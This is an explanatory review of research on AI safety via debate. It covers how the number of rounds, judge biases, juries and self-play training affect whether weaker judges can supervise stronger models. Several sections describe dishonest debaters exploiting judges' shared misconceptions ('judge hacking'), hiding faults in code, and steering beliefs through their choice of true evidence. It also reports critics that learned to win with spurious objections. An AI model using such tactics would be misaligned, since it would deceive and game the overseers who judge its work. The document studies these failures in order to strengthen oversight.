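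The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations but no arguments, so adding arguments to the evidence did not help them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that one turn was too short, because the writers had argued independently and nobody had pointed out the flaws in the other side's case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired professional writers to produce a counter-argument to each existing argument. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32. They chose an answer after reading the arguments and again after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes each time. The judges were right 72.8% of the time before the counter-arguments and 72.2% after. When they saw only the story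 and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points.

In a second version, the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining when unsure. The share of correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% with counter-arguments and from 63.3% to 66.7% without them. The counter-arguments therefore do not explain the improvement, and statistical tests found no reliable effect of either the counter-arguments or the second turn.

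Both studies let the judges look through the story themselves, which left the debaters less to add. Nobody replied to the counter-arguments, so even the two-turn version had little back-and-forth. Debate began to help in later experiments that hid the story from the judge and let the debaters answer each other over several rounds.

### A judge who decides when to stop

In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided after each round whether to continue. Judges stopped after 2.7 rounds on average when two people debated, and after 4.0 when one person acted as a consultant. Each extra round took 0.05 points off the judge's score, which is about what a judge would lose by giving the correct answer a probability of 77% instead of 80%.

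The questions again came from QuALITY, but these judges saw only what the debaters showed them. Most of the debaters were experienced, and 12 of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. Each statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations the judge could trust to be exact. In the debates, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story. They were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

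Some judges stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, they had stopped right after changing their minds, before either debater could respond. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases. These figures don't prove that stopping early causes mistakes, because judges may stop early just as often in debates they get right. Comparing short debates with long ones wouldn't settle this either, since judges tend to continue when a question is hard.

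When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The AI debates were longer than the human ones, averaging 3.8 rounds, but 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 was also poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

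### One to six rounds between AI models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran debates of one to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, again without showing the judge the story. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With further rounds, GPT-4-Turbo kept most of its accuracy, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate. But in consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. Khan and colleagues think this is because judges become less inclined to go along with the consultant as they ask more questions.

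They still used three rounds in their main experiments, because debaters need a round to present their case, a round to attack the other side's and a round to defend their own. Both debaters wrote at the same time, in at most 150 words per round. To make them more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. With these debaters, AI debates clearly beat consultancy, unlike the GPT-4 debates of a few months earlier:

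| Source | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The researchers did not vary the number of rounds for human judges. In a survey of 16 of these judges, none said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. Self-reports are weaker evidence than measurements, but these suggest that the results for AI judges may not carry over to people.

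In one version, judges could steer the debate by asking either debater questions after each round. Human judges who could do this were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript. With AI judges, the questions slightly lowered accuracy.

The length of each round can affect AI judges, which tend to prefer longer arguments even when they are worse. Khan and colleagues capped the word count for this reason. Kenton and colleagues had to do the same when they trained debaters, because without a limit the critic's messages grew until the critic won almost every debate. People seem less sensitive to length. One of Khan's pilot studies compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with ones of 300 to 350 words, and human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across the main test and all the pilots with GPT-4 debaters.

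### When the judge sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested whether these results hold beyond QuALITY. Cutting debates or consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the judge could not see the source text. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

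Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of questions, but consultancy is easier to beat than a judge working without help. On the hidden-passage questions, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with a debate than without help. Every judge did better reading the passage itself than judging a debate about it.

On text questions with shared information, the benefit nearly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

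Much of the success on QuALITY may therefore come from the debaters finding the right passages for the judge. Khan and colleagues found support for this when they gave AI judges only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Debate can still help people who have the same information as the debaters, since Carro and colleagues found that three-turn debates on scientific topics made human judges more accurate even though no text was hidden from them.

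*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the clearest test of later rounds. It uses models from 2026 on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and the two exchange two more rounds of speeches. A weaker model sees the problem and the whole exchange, and judges whether the solution is correct.

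Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairs of debater and judge, by 14 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. In one of these pairs, the gain shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues then removed the speeches and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, the first criticism accounted for the whole gain, and the judge gave the same verdict as it had with the speeches in 94% to 99% of cases.

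In these three pairs, later speeches had little room to improve accuracy, because judges who read the critic's first statement were already about as accurate as the critic itself. A rebuttal could have raised accuracy further only by exposing the critic's own mistakes. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, so its statements gave the judge little help, and extra rounds did not change that.

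The one exception to the flat results comes from training experiments by Kenton and colleagues. When they weakened the judge, adding a rebuttal from the debater that had written the solution helped the judge resist being misled. Training may matter because it rewards a critic for misleading objections, which a rebuttal can correct. Models that are only instructed to debate may make few such objections.

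### Comparisons with other methods

Even if extra rounds add little, debate may still compare well with other ways of supervising a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated four such methods as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and measured how the results change with the players' general ability. The games were debate, Mafia (in which players try to identify a hidden saboteur), Backdoor Code (in which a model hides a weakness in a program) and Wargames.

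They then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. They measured the difference in ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 10 games out of 11. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall further against stronger systems. The games differ in much more than their form of oversight, and the comparison does not show how well a longer debate would work.

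*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses multiple rounds, but to help two models work through a disagreement about a question. The models have up to five turns. In each turn, both look for the crux, the specific premise or step that divides them. Each then reconsiders its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree, and a weaker model gives the final verdict.

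The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. Everyone saw the same material. Averaged over all combinations of models and question sets, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Five-turn debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate five-turn cases (double consultancy) | 57.0% |
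| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, although the gain was 4.3 points with one pair of models and 21.3 with the other. The judges in the debates did no better than chance at choosing between the two proposed answers. They also did worse than judges who read two separate cases with the same number of turns, so in this setting the debaters' replies to each other made the judge less accurate on average.

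The collaborative method also leaves the judge with little to do. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their answer in at least 99.5% of those. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally try to find the truth, which debate is not supposed to require. They warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. Collaboration was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges, but debate was about 3 points better with stronger ones.

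In this respect the method resembles the consensus-seeking discussions that are also called debate. Extra rounds have an obvious use in those discussions, because the participants can change their answers. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a pilot with three models and 50 difficult science questions, in which the accuracy of the majority answer rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. But extra rounds do not always help. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models did best after a single exchange, with 79.7% accuracy, and one of them often got stuck in loops when the discussion continued.

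### Why extra rounds add so little

At least three explanations could account for the flat results, and each leaves different traces in a transcript:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Debaters repeat themselves | Later rounds contain little new material |
| The judge loses track | Accuracy falls in long debates, especially with weak judges |
| The decisive evidence comes first | Later rounds contain new material, but verdicts stay the same |

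In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, a third of GPT-4's quotations were repeats, and judges said it was hard to get new ones. Khan and colleagues read every debate that their human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often by reusing earlier ones when the story contained a better passage. This suggests an extra round could help if the debater used it well.

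Human debaters, who rarely repeated themselves, also gave the judge more information per round. Michael and colleagues measured this in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Human debates supplied 0.09 bits per round and AI debates almost none. But this measure also drops sharply when judges are confident and wrong, so repetition may explain only part of the difference.

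The clearest sign that judges lose track of the debate is that GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy declines after two rounds. If later rounds only repeated earlier arguments, accuracy should level off rather than fall. *MADRAG* (2026) provides similar evidence from essay scoring, where one model defends an essay, another criticises it, and a judge model assigns a score. The scores were much less stable after two rounds than after one, which the paper attributes to wordiness, drift and contradictions between distant parts of the transcript.

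Khan and colleagues suggested another reason for the decline: the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. Their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. When GPT-4-Turbo rated how convincing individual arguments were, its ratings fell with each round for the wrong answer and rose for the right one. But GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge whose accuracy didn't decline, so weaker judges may have reacted differently.

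In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments reached nearly the same verdicts with and without the later speeches, so losing track of the debate cannot explain those results. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges were more likely to check the critic's claims for themselves when the transcript included the later speeches. In one of these pairs, the share of correct verdicts that involved such a check rose from 25% to 53%. The longer transcripts did not overwhelm these judges or make them more accurate.

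In the same results, at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairs changed. This rules out the possibility that later rounds correct many verdicts and turn just as many correct ones into wrong ones, which average accuracy alone can't exclude. The small number of changes fits the third explanation, at least for programs and puzzles, where one counterexample can settle the matter. It fits repetition equally well, because speeches that add nothing new would also leave the verdicts unchanged.

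The data can therefore distinguish judges losing track of the debate from the other two explanations, but they cannot distinguish repetition from decisive evidence appearing early. To do that, researchers would have to fix the number of rounds in advance, then measure the judge's probability after each round and the amount of new evidence in it. Michael and colleagues recorded both measures, but their judges chose when to stop, so the later rounds come mostly from debates in which the judge was still unsure.

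The explanations may also apply to different cases. The decline with more rounds appeared in experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than those of 2026. Elasky and colleagues used newer models but tested only two rounds of speeches after the opening statements.

### How far these debates are from the proofs

These results don't contradict the theorems, because the experiments used different debate rules from the ones the theorems assume. In the protocol that halves the disputed part of a computation each round, a computation of 1,024 steps still has 128 in dispute after three rounds. A judge who can check only one step has no basis for a verdict until all ten rounds are complete. In a free-text debate, the judge can choose an answer at any point, and nothing ensures that the question gets narrower with each round.

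Extra rounds also give the judge more to read in free-text debate than in recursive debate. Khan and colleagues allow up to 300 words per round, so a twenty-round debate could reach 6,000 words. That is longer than a typical QuALITY story, so reading the story would be quicker.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that the 2018 proposal was stricter because the judge needed to rule on only one component to validate the whole debate. Elasky and colleagues also distinguish their format from doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate. They add that the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their format, so their results provide little evidence about how often such arguments would occur.

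The theorems also assume debaters that play well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* says the guarantees apply only once training has converged, and suggests that models trained to debate might learn to attack the other side's claims more effectively in later rounds. In the experiments with fixed debaters, the honest side often missed its best evidence. Developers had also trained many of the models to be honest, which may have made them unusually bad at lying.

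Two earlier studies, the OpenAI team's human trials and Guan and Hou's test of the prover-estimator protocol with small models, came closer to the protocols that have proofs. Neither shows whether more rounds make judges more accurate when each round makes the question smaller.

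## When the judge is biased or can be steered

Some of a judge's errors are random, such as when a tired rater misreads a clause that another rater would read correctly. Others are systematic because most people share the misconception behind them. Asking more people, the method used in proofs that allow for noisy judgment, averages out random errors but makes a shared misconception more likely to decide the verdict.

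Suppose an AI system has drafted a lease with five clauses, one of which is unlawful. Four clauses deal with familiar matters, where 80% of people would recognise a fault. The fifth deals with a rule that most people misunderstand, and only 30% would recognise a fault there. One debater claims that the lease is lawful, and the other narrows the dispute to the faulty clause. The chance of a correct verdict depends on which clause that is:

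| Where the fault is | One judge | Majority of eleven independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| In a familiar clause | 80% | 99% |
| In the fifth clause | 30% | 8% |
| Equally often in each of the five | 70% | 81% |

A developer who tested the judges on leases with faults in random places would find that individual judges were right 70% of the time and juries of eleven 81% of the time. But a debater is rewarded when its lie goes undetected, so training may lead it to put its faults in the fifth clause, where the same juries would be right only 8% of the time. An honest opponent can't prevent this because it has to argue about whichever clause contains the fault, just as it has to argue about the one step that a judge gets wrong in a 1,024-step computation if the fault is there.

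An honest debater can choose which statement to dispute when a false conclusion rests on several false statements. In the dispute over 99 papers, suppose only 40 support the assumption. A debater that claims a majority do must lie about at least ten papers, and its opponent can dispute one that the judge will assess correctly. To choose that paper, the opponent has to predict the judge's mistakes.

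Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. They consider it crucial that judges are reliable on the worst claim the debaters can reach, not just on average. They suggest diverse juries as a remedy and predict that larger juries won't help if the jurors share a bias.

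### Allowing for a small share of wrong answers

Most of the theory treats human judgment as a black box, as Li and colleagues note, so it can't be used to locate a judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines a protocol that doesn't require locating them. Debater A defends a claim and debater B attacks it. B may replace the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of all possible questions, so an honest B can correct the judge's mistakes. To stop B from choosing these questions during the debate, the protocol saves a copy of B at the start, and this copy decides whether each answer may be replaced. Sampling questions shows whether the copy allows replacements for more than a fraction ε of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win exactly when it has an argument that survives errors on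 any fraction ε of the questions.

It is hard to decide which set of questions to use when measuring ε, the fraction the judge gets wrong. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may end most debates on unusual questions within that 1%, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe. Developers can at least see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, and could measure the judge's errors on those.

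A commenter on the post objected that measuring errors requires correct answers to compare with. One reply was that teams with more expertise and time could answer a sample of the questions. This is least likely to work for alignment research, where, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), many tasks have no clear criteria and human judgment of them is systematically flawed.

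The same commenter pointed out that the allowance can also defeat a correct argument. If ε is a fraction of all possible questions, every question about leases might fit within it, and B could replace all the answers that A needs. The post also leaves unsolved the problem that B's copy would have to work out in advance which answers to reject throughout the debate.

### Judges who already hold a belief

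A judge's prior beliefs are an obvious source of systematic error. Carro and colleagues measured these beliefs before each debate, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For example, a person who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a more specific statement about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. They selected participants so that about half in each condition held the false general belief.

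The study collected 507 human judgments in five conditions, including consultancy, debate and group discussion. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no information about the judge's beliefs. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already run a similar test with 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease, and half were sceptical of it. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o, and judges could question them during the three rounds.

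| Study | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In both studies, debate made judges more accurate and consultancy did not. The gain in the newer study is larger but less certain. Its percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges being correct before the debate and 53 after it. This improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges started below 50%, and with 92 judges a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. When other judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was also not distinguishable from chance.

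Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for judges with mainstream beliefs, at 15.2 percentage points, compared with a non-significant 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges about 7 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

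Judges who firmly believed a wrong answer were the least likely to correct it after a debate. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 33.3% of those with high confidence. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25.

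Judges may also be biased in favour of the system they are supervising. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to questions on subjects such as contract law and surgery. After checking the answers online, people trusted them more, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers did not test multi-round debate, so it is unclear whether an opponent would have corrected this.

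### AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. The results varied from model to model:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Significant gain |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | Not significant |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | Not significant |
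| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | Not significant (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Significant fall |

Most of these models probably had the facts already, so a debate could add little and might mislead them. The researchers therefore instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose 7 points with debate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose 10. Debate tended to reinforce whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false.

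Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such a role. Carro and colleagues suggest that their results differed because their instructions may have overridden more of what the models knew. Those instructions also told judges to argue from the assigned belief but to change their minds if the debate gave good reasons, so a changed verdict may reflect how a model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how it weighs evidence.

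### Presentation and attention

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether presentation alone can change a verdict. 369 people each read a six-turn debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to appeal to a known bias, without changing the evidence in the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right.

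The opposing debater could not react, because its speeches stayed the same when the other side's changed. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction. The result therefore shows that people are susceptible to presentation, but not how much a debater could benefit against an opponent that responds. Such an opponent might weaken the effect, since judges who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

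Judges don't always act on a flaw that a debater points out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* examined twelve logic-puzzle debates that the strongest AI judge had decided wrongly. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Human judges overlook arguments too. Michael and colleagues found that their judges had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the human debates they got wrong, and had been persuaded by rhetoric and style in 8%.

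Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the stories as well as the speaking order.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues tested juries by combining the answers of people who had judged the same statements. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

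Most of that improvement came from the debate itself. Individual judges in the combined data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple vote added about one point and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. Weighting helped because confident judges were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. This link between confidence and accuracy may not hold once debaters train against the judge, since in the same study consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy. AISI lists using raters' confidence to weight training signals as an open research question.

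Discussion between jurors did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after groups talked for three to ten minutes about the debate they had read.

Voting, with or without weights, did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of AI judges, and seven judges did no better than three. The accuracy of panels that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. These panels consisted of copies of one model, and judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, giving up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Diverse panels, with different models and personas, showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, so the remedy the theory suggests for AI judges remains largely untested.

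Using different models does not guarantee different errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested AI judges on whether answers were correct, without a debate. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, at three times the computing cost. The top judges shared most of their mistakes. If any two judges' errors have correlation r, then K judges reduce random variation only as much as this many independent ones:

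K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, seven are worth 1.75, and no jury is worth more than 2.

Human juries take a lot of time. Each session in the study by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes. If every judge were right 70% of the time on every claim, and their errors were independent, a majority vote of fifteen judges would be right 95% of the time, but it would take almost three hours of human time per claim. If accuracy varied between claims, as it does between the clauses of the lease, the same fifteen judges would do worse. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that having several people evaluate each of 60 debates was impractical, so the study tried an AI jury instead. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and there was no way to check its verdicts without human experts, so the study did not rely on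 them.

### A correct verdict and a safe interaction

An unbiased judge who always reaches the right verdict can still be misled by a debate. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater that says so wins. Many selections of true evidence would prove this, and the debater can choose one that also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The cause doesn't affect the verdict, so the opponent has no reason to dispute it, and the judge may accept an explanation that nobody has examined.

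Holland and colleagues therefore distinguish between honesty about the disputed claim and the safety of the whole interaction, which also depends on which true statements a debater chooses and how it frames and orders them.

Correct answers can convey extra information even without any hidden aim. Suppose faulty invoices come from two departments, three quarters of them from one, and an auditor asks a program to find one faulty invoice. A program that searches at random will return an invoice from that department three times out of four, so its answer is also evidence about the departments. A debater with its own aim could deliberately choose which correct answer to give. The mathematical results concern how much information a transcript reveals in a particular protocol. Holland and colleagues did not test whether people's beliefs change.

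### Restricted formats and shorter turns

Developers can limit what debaters write. The debates in the study by Liu and colleagues had fixed stages and a ban on outside facts, but presentation still affected the verdicts. A stricter rule would allow only quotations. Quotations worked best for the AI judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, but they misled some of Ought's human judges, who would have had to spend time reading more of the text to avoid this.

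Shorter turns save time. Six turns of 100 words take two or three minutes to read, and Carro and colleagues chose that limit to keep people's attention. They did not compare it with longer turns, so the study doesn't show that short turns make judges less biased. Liu and colleagues varied length along with other features, but none had a statistically significant effect by itself. Very short turns also create ambiguity, as the OpenAI team found with its 250-character claims, and the extra questions needed to resolve it take time.

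Holland and colleagues mention shorter debates and less precise reports as ways to limit unwanted information, but they tested neither. A shorter debate gives a debater fewer chances to convey such information, though a recursive debate that stops early leaves the judge with more to check.

Rounding would cause a different problem in doubly-efficient debate with variable answers. The written proof allows reported probabilities to be wrong by only about 0.17 percentage points, but rounding to whole percentages can shift them by up to half a point, so an honest debater might lose. Holland and colleagues instead analyse a remedy that compares a debater's reports with human answers over many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a persistent deviation one tenth the size of the smallest that a single-round check can reveal, but people have to supply answers for all 100.

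Changing the order of the speeches adds no work for the judges. If half of a jury reads one debater first and the other half reads its opponent first, any preference for the first speaker should largely cancel out. Carro and colleagues used both orders for every debate.

Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. They cite courtroom research in which similar aids made judges' decisions more alike, but they have not tested the checklists in debates. Filling one in would also lengthen every judgment. Closer agreement means less random error, but judges who follow the same checklist can still all make the same mistake.

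## Training models by multi-round debate, and what a guarantee would show

When developers train a model by debate, the judge's verdicts decide what the model learns. A mistake in one debate does little harm, but training can turn a mistake the judge makes regularly into a habit of the model. A training method therefore has to make the judge right at the start and keep the answers good over many thousands of debates before the same judge.

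### From a verdict to a training signal

In self-play, the model learns from both sides of each debate. After the verdict, a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the model more likely to write statements like the winner's and less likely to write statements like the loser's. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, training that rewards a trick for winning debates also rewards the opposing side for learning to answer it.

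The judge gives a verdict only at the end of the debate, but the training algorithm has to use it to encourage or discourage each statement. If a debater opens well but later blunders and loses, an algorithm that discourages all of its statements discourages the good opening too. Such errors average out over many debates, but slowly. If one kind of opening wins 55% of debates and another wins 50%, it takes about 800 debates with each before the difference stands out clearly from random variation. Each turn added after the opening is another chance for something else to decide the debate.

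Kenton and colleagues reduce this problem by varying one turn at a time. For each question, the algorithm picks a turn at random, such as the critic's reply to a solution. The model writes the debate up to that point once, then writes several versions of the reply. The debate continues from each version to a separate verdict. All versions follow the same opening, so a difference in reward can only come from the reply or from what follows it. The algorithm then updates the model on that reply alone. The drawback is that each turn gets only a third of the training in a three-turn debate, and a fortieth in a debate of twenty rounds.

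Sampling several versions of every turn would give a more precise comparison, but the cost grows exponentially with the length of the debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, did this in 2026 with 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. Adding 20 replies to each rebuttal would raise that to more than a million calls and about $10,000.

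Recursive protocols can assign credit more directly. Prover-estimator debate, for example, rewards the prover after each split, so part of its total reward depends on that round alone. But the stakes have to grow from round to round, so the last rounds still dominate the total.

### Why the type of equilibrium matters

If honesty is a dominant strategy, a debater earns the most reward by being honest at every stage of training, even while its opponent is weak or dishonest. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, being honest earns the most reward only while the opponent's replies are close to the best available, so training has to keep them close.

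A debater defending faulty code might hide the faults in library calls. When its opponent learns to check those calls, the debater moves the faults to configuration files. The opponent then gets no reward for checking library calls and gradually stops, so the debater moves the faults back. Each change improves a debater's results against its current opponent, but the code gets no better. Giving one side more training updates can help it keep up, though this was not enough for Guan and Hou's small models.

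A developer can test a dominant strategy against any opponent. But showing that training has reached a Stackelberg equilibrium requires showing that no better reply exists, and the developer may have to train a new opponent to do that.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching debaters from slightly different stages of training. The debater that wrote solutions improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved until about 25%. After that, the researchers saw no clear cycles. This is evidence that the debaters had settled into stable behaviour, but not that the behaviour was honest.

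Honesty was not a dominant strategy for the critic. It received whatever reward the solver did not, so a critic facing a correct solution earned more from a convincing false objection than from admitting that the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had instructed most of their critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. These critics often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Critics instructed to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way.

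### Better judges and better answers

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success with training debaters. An attempt the year before had not made judges significantly more accurate. The debates used questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset, with the choices cut down to two answers per question. Half the time, a debater had to defend the wrong answer. The researchers trained the debaters with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other.

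Because the researchers assigned the answers, the study could show that the judge chose better, but not that the model gave better answers. Developers usually care more about the model's answers, since a model in use may answer without debate.

Wells and colleagues (2026) let the model write its own solutions. As Kenton and colleagues describe the design, the reward came from debates about mathematics problems before a weaker judge, with one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, playing both roles. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

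A solver model can learn better mathematics even when its critic misleads the judge, because training only requires that good and bad solutions receive different rewards. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts just 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, fewer than half of the verdicts are right. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. Once the critic can defeat correct and wrong solutions equally often, the reward no longer distinguishes between them and the solver stops learning from it.

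Kenton and colleagues note that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), which made it weaker than it needed to be. In their own study, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a model with more to learn.

### Training with and without a critic

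Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. When the judge tried the problems itself, it got about 67% right. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

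In the baseline, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In debate, a critic replied to the solution first. A third version used the known correct answers as the reward, to show roughly how much the model could learn. The researchers did not use the correct answers to train the other two, only to measure the results. The table gives the highest accuracy each version reached on problems outside the training set:

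| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, but that is only about two percentage points. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, whereas it fell with the judge alone. A developer with no answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

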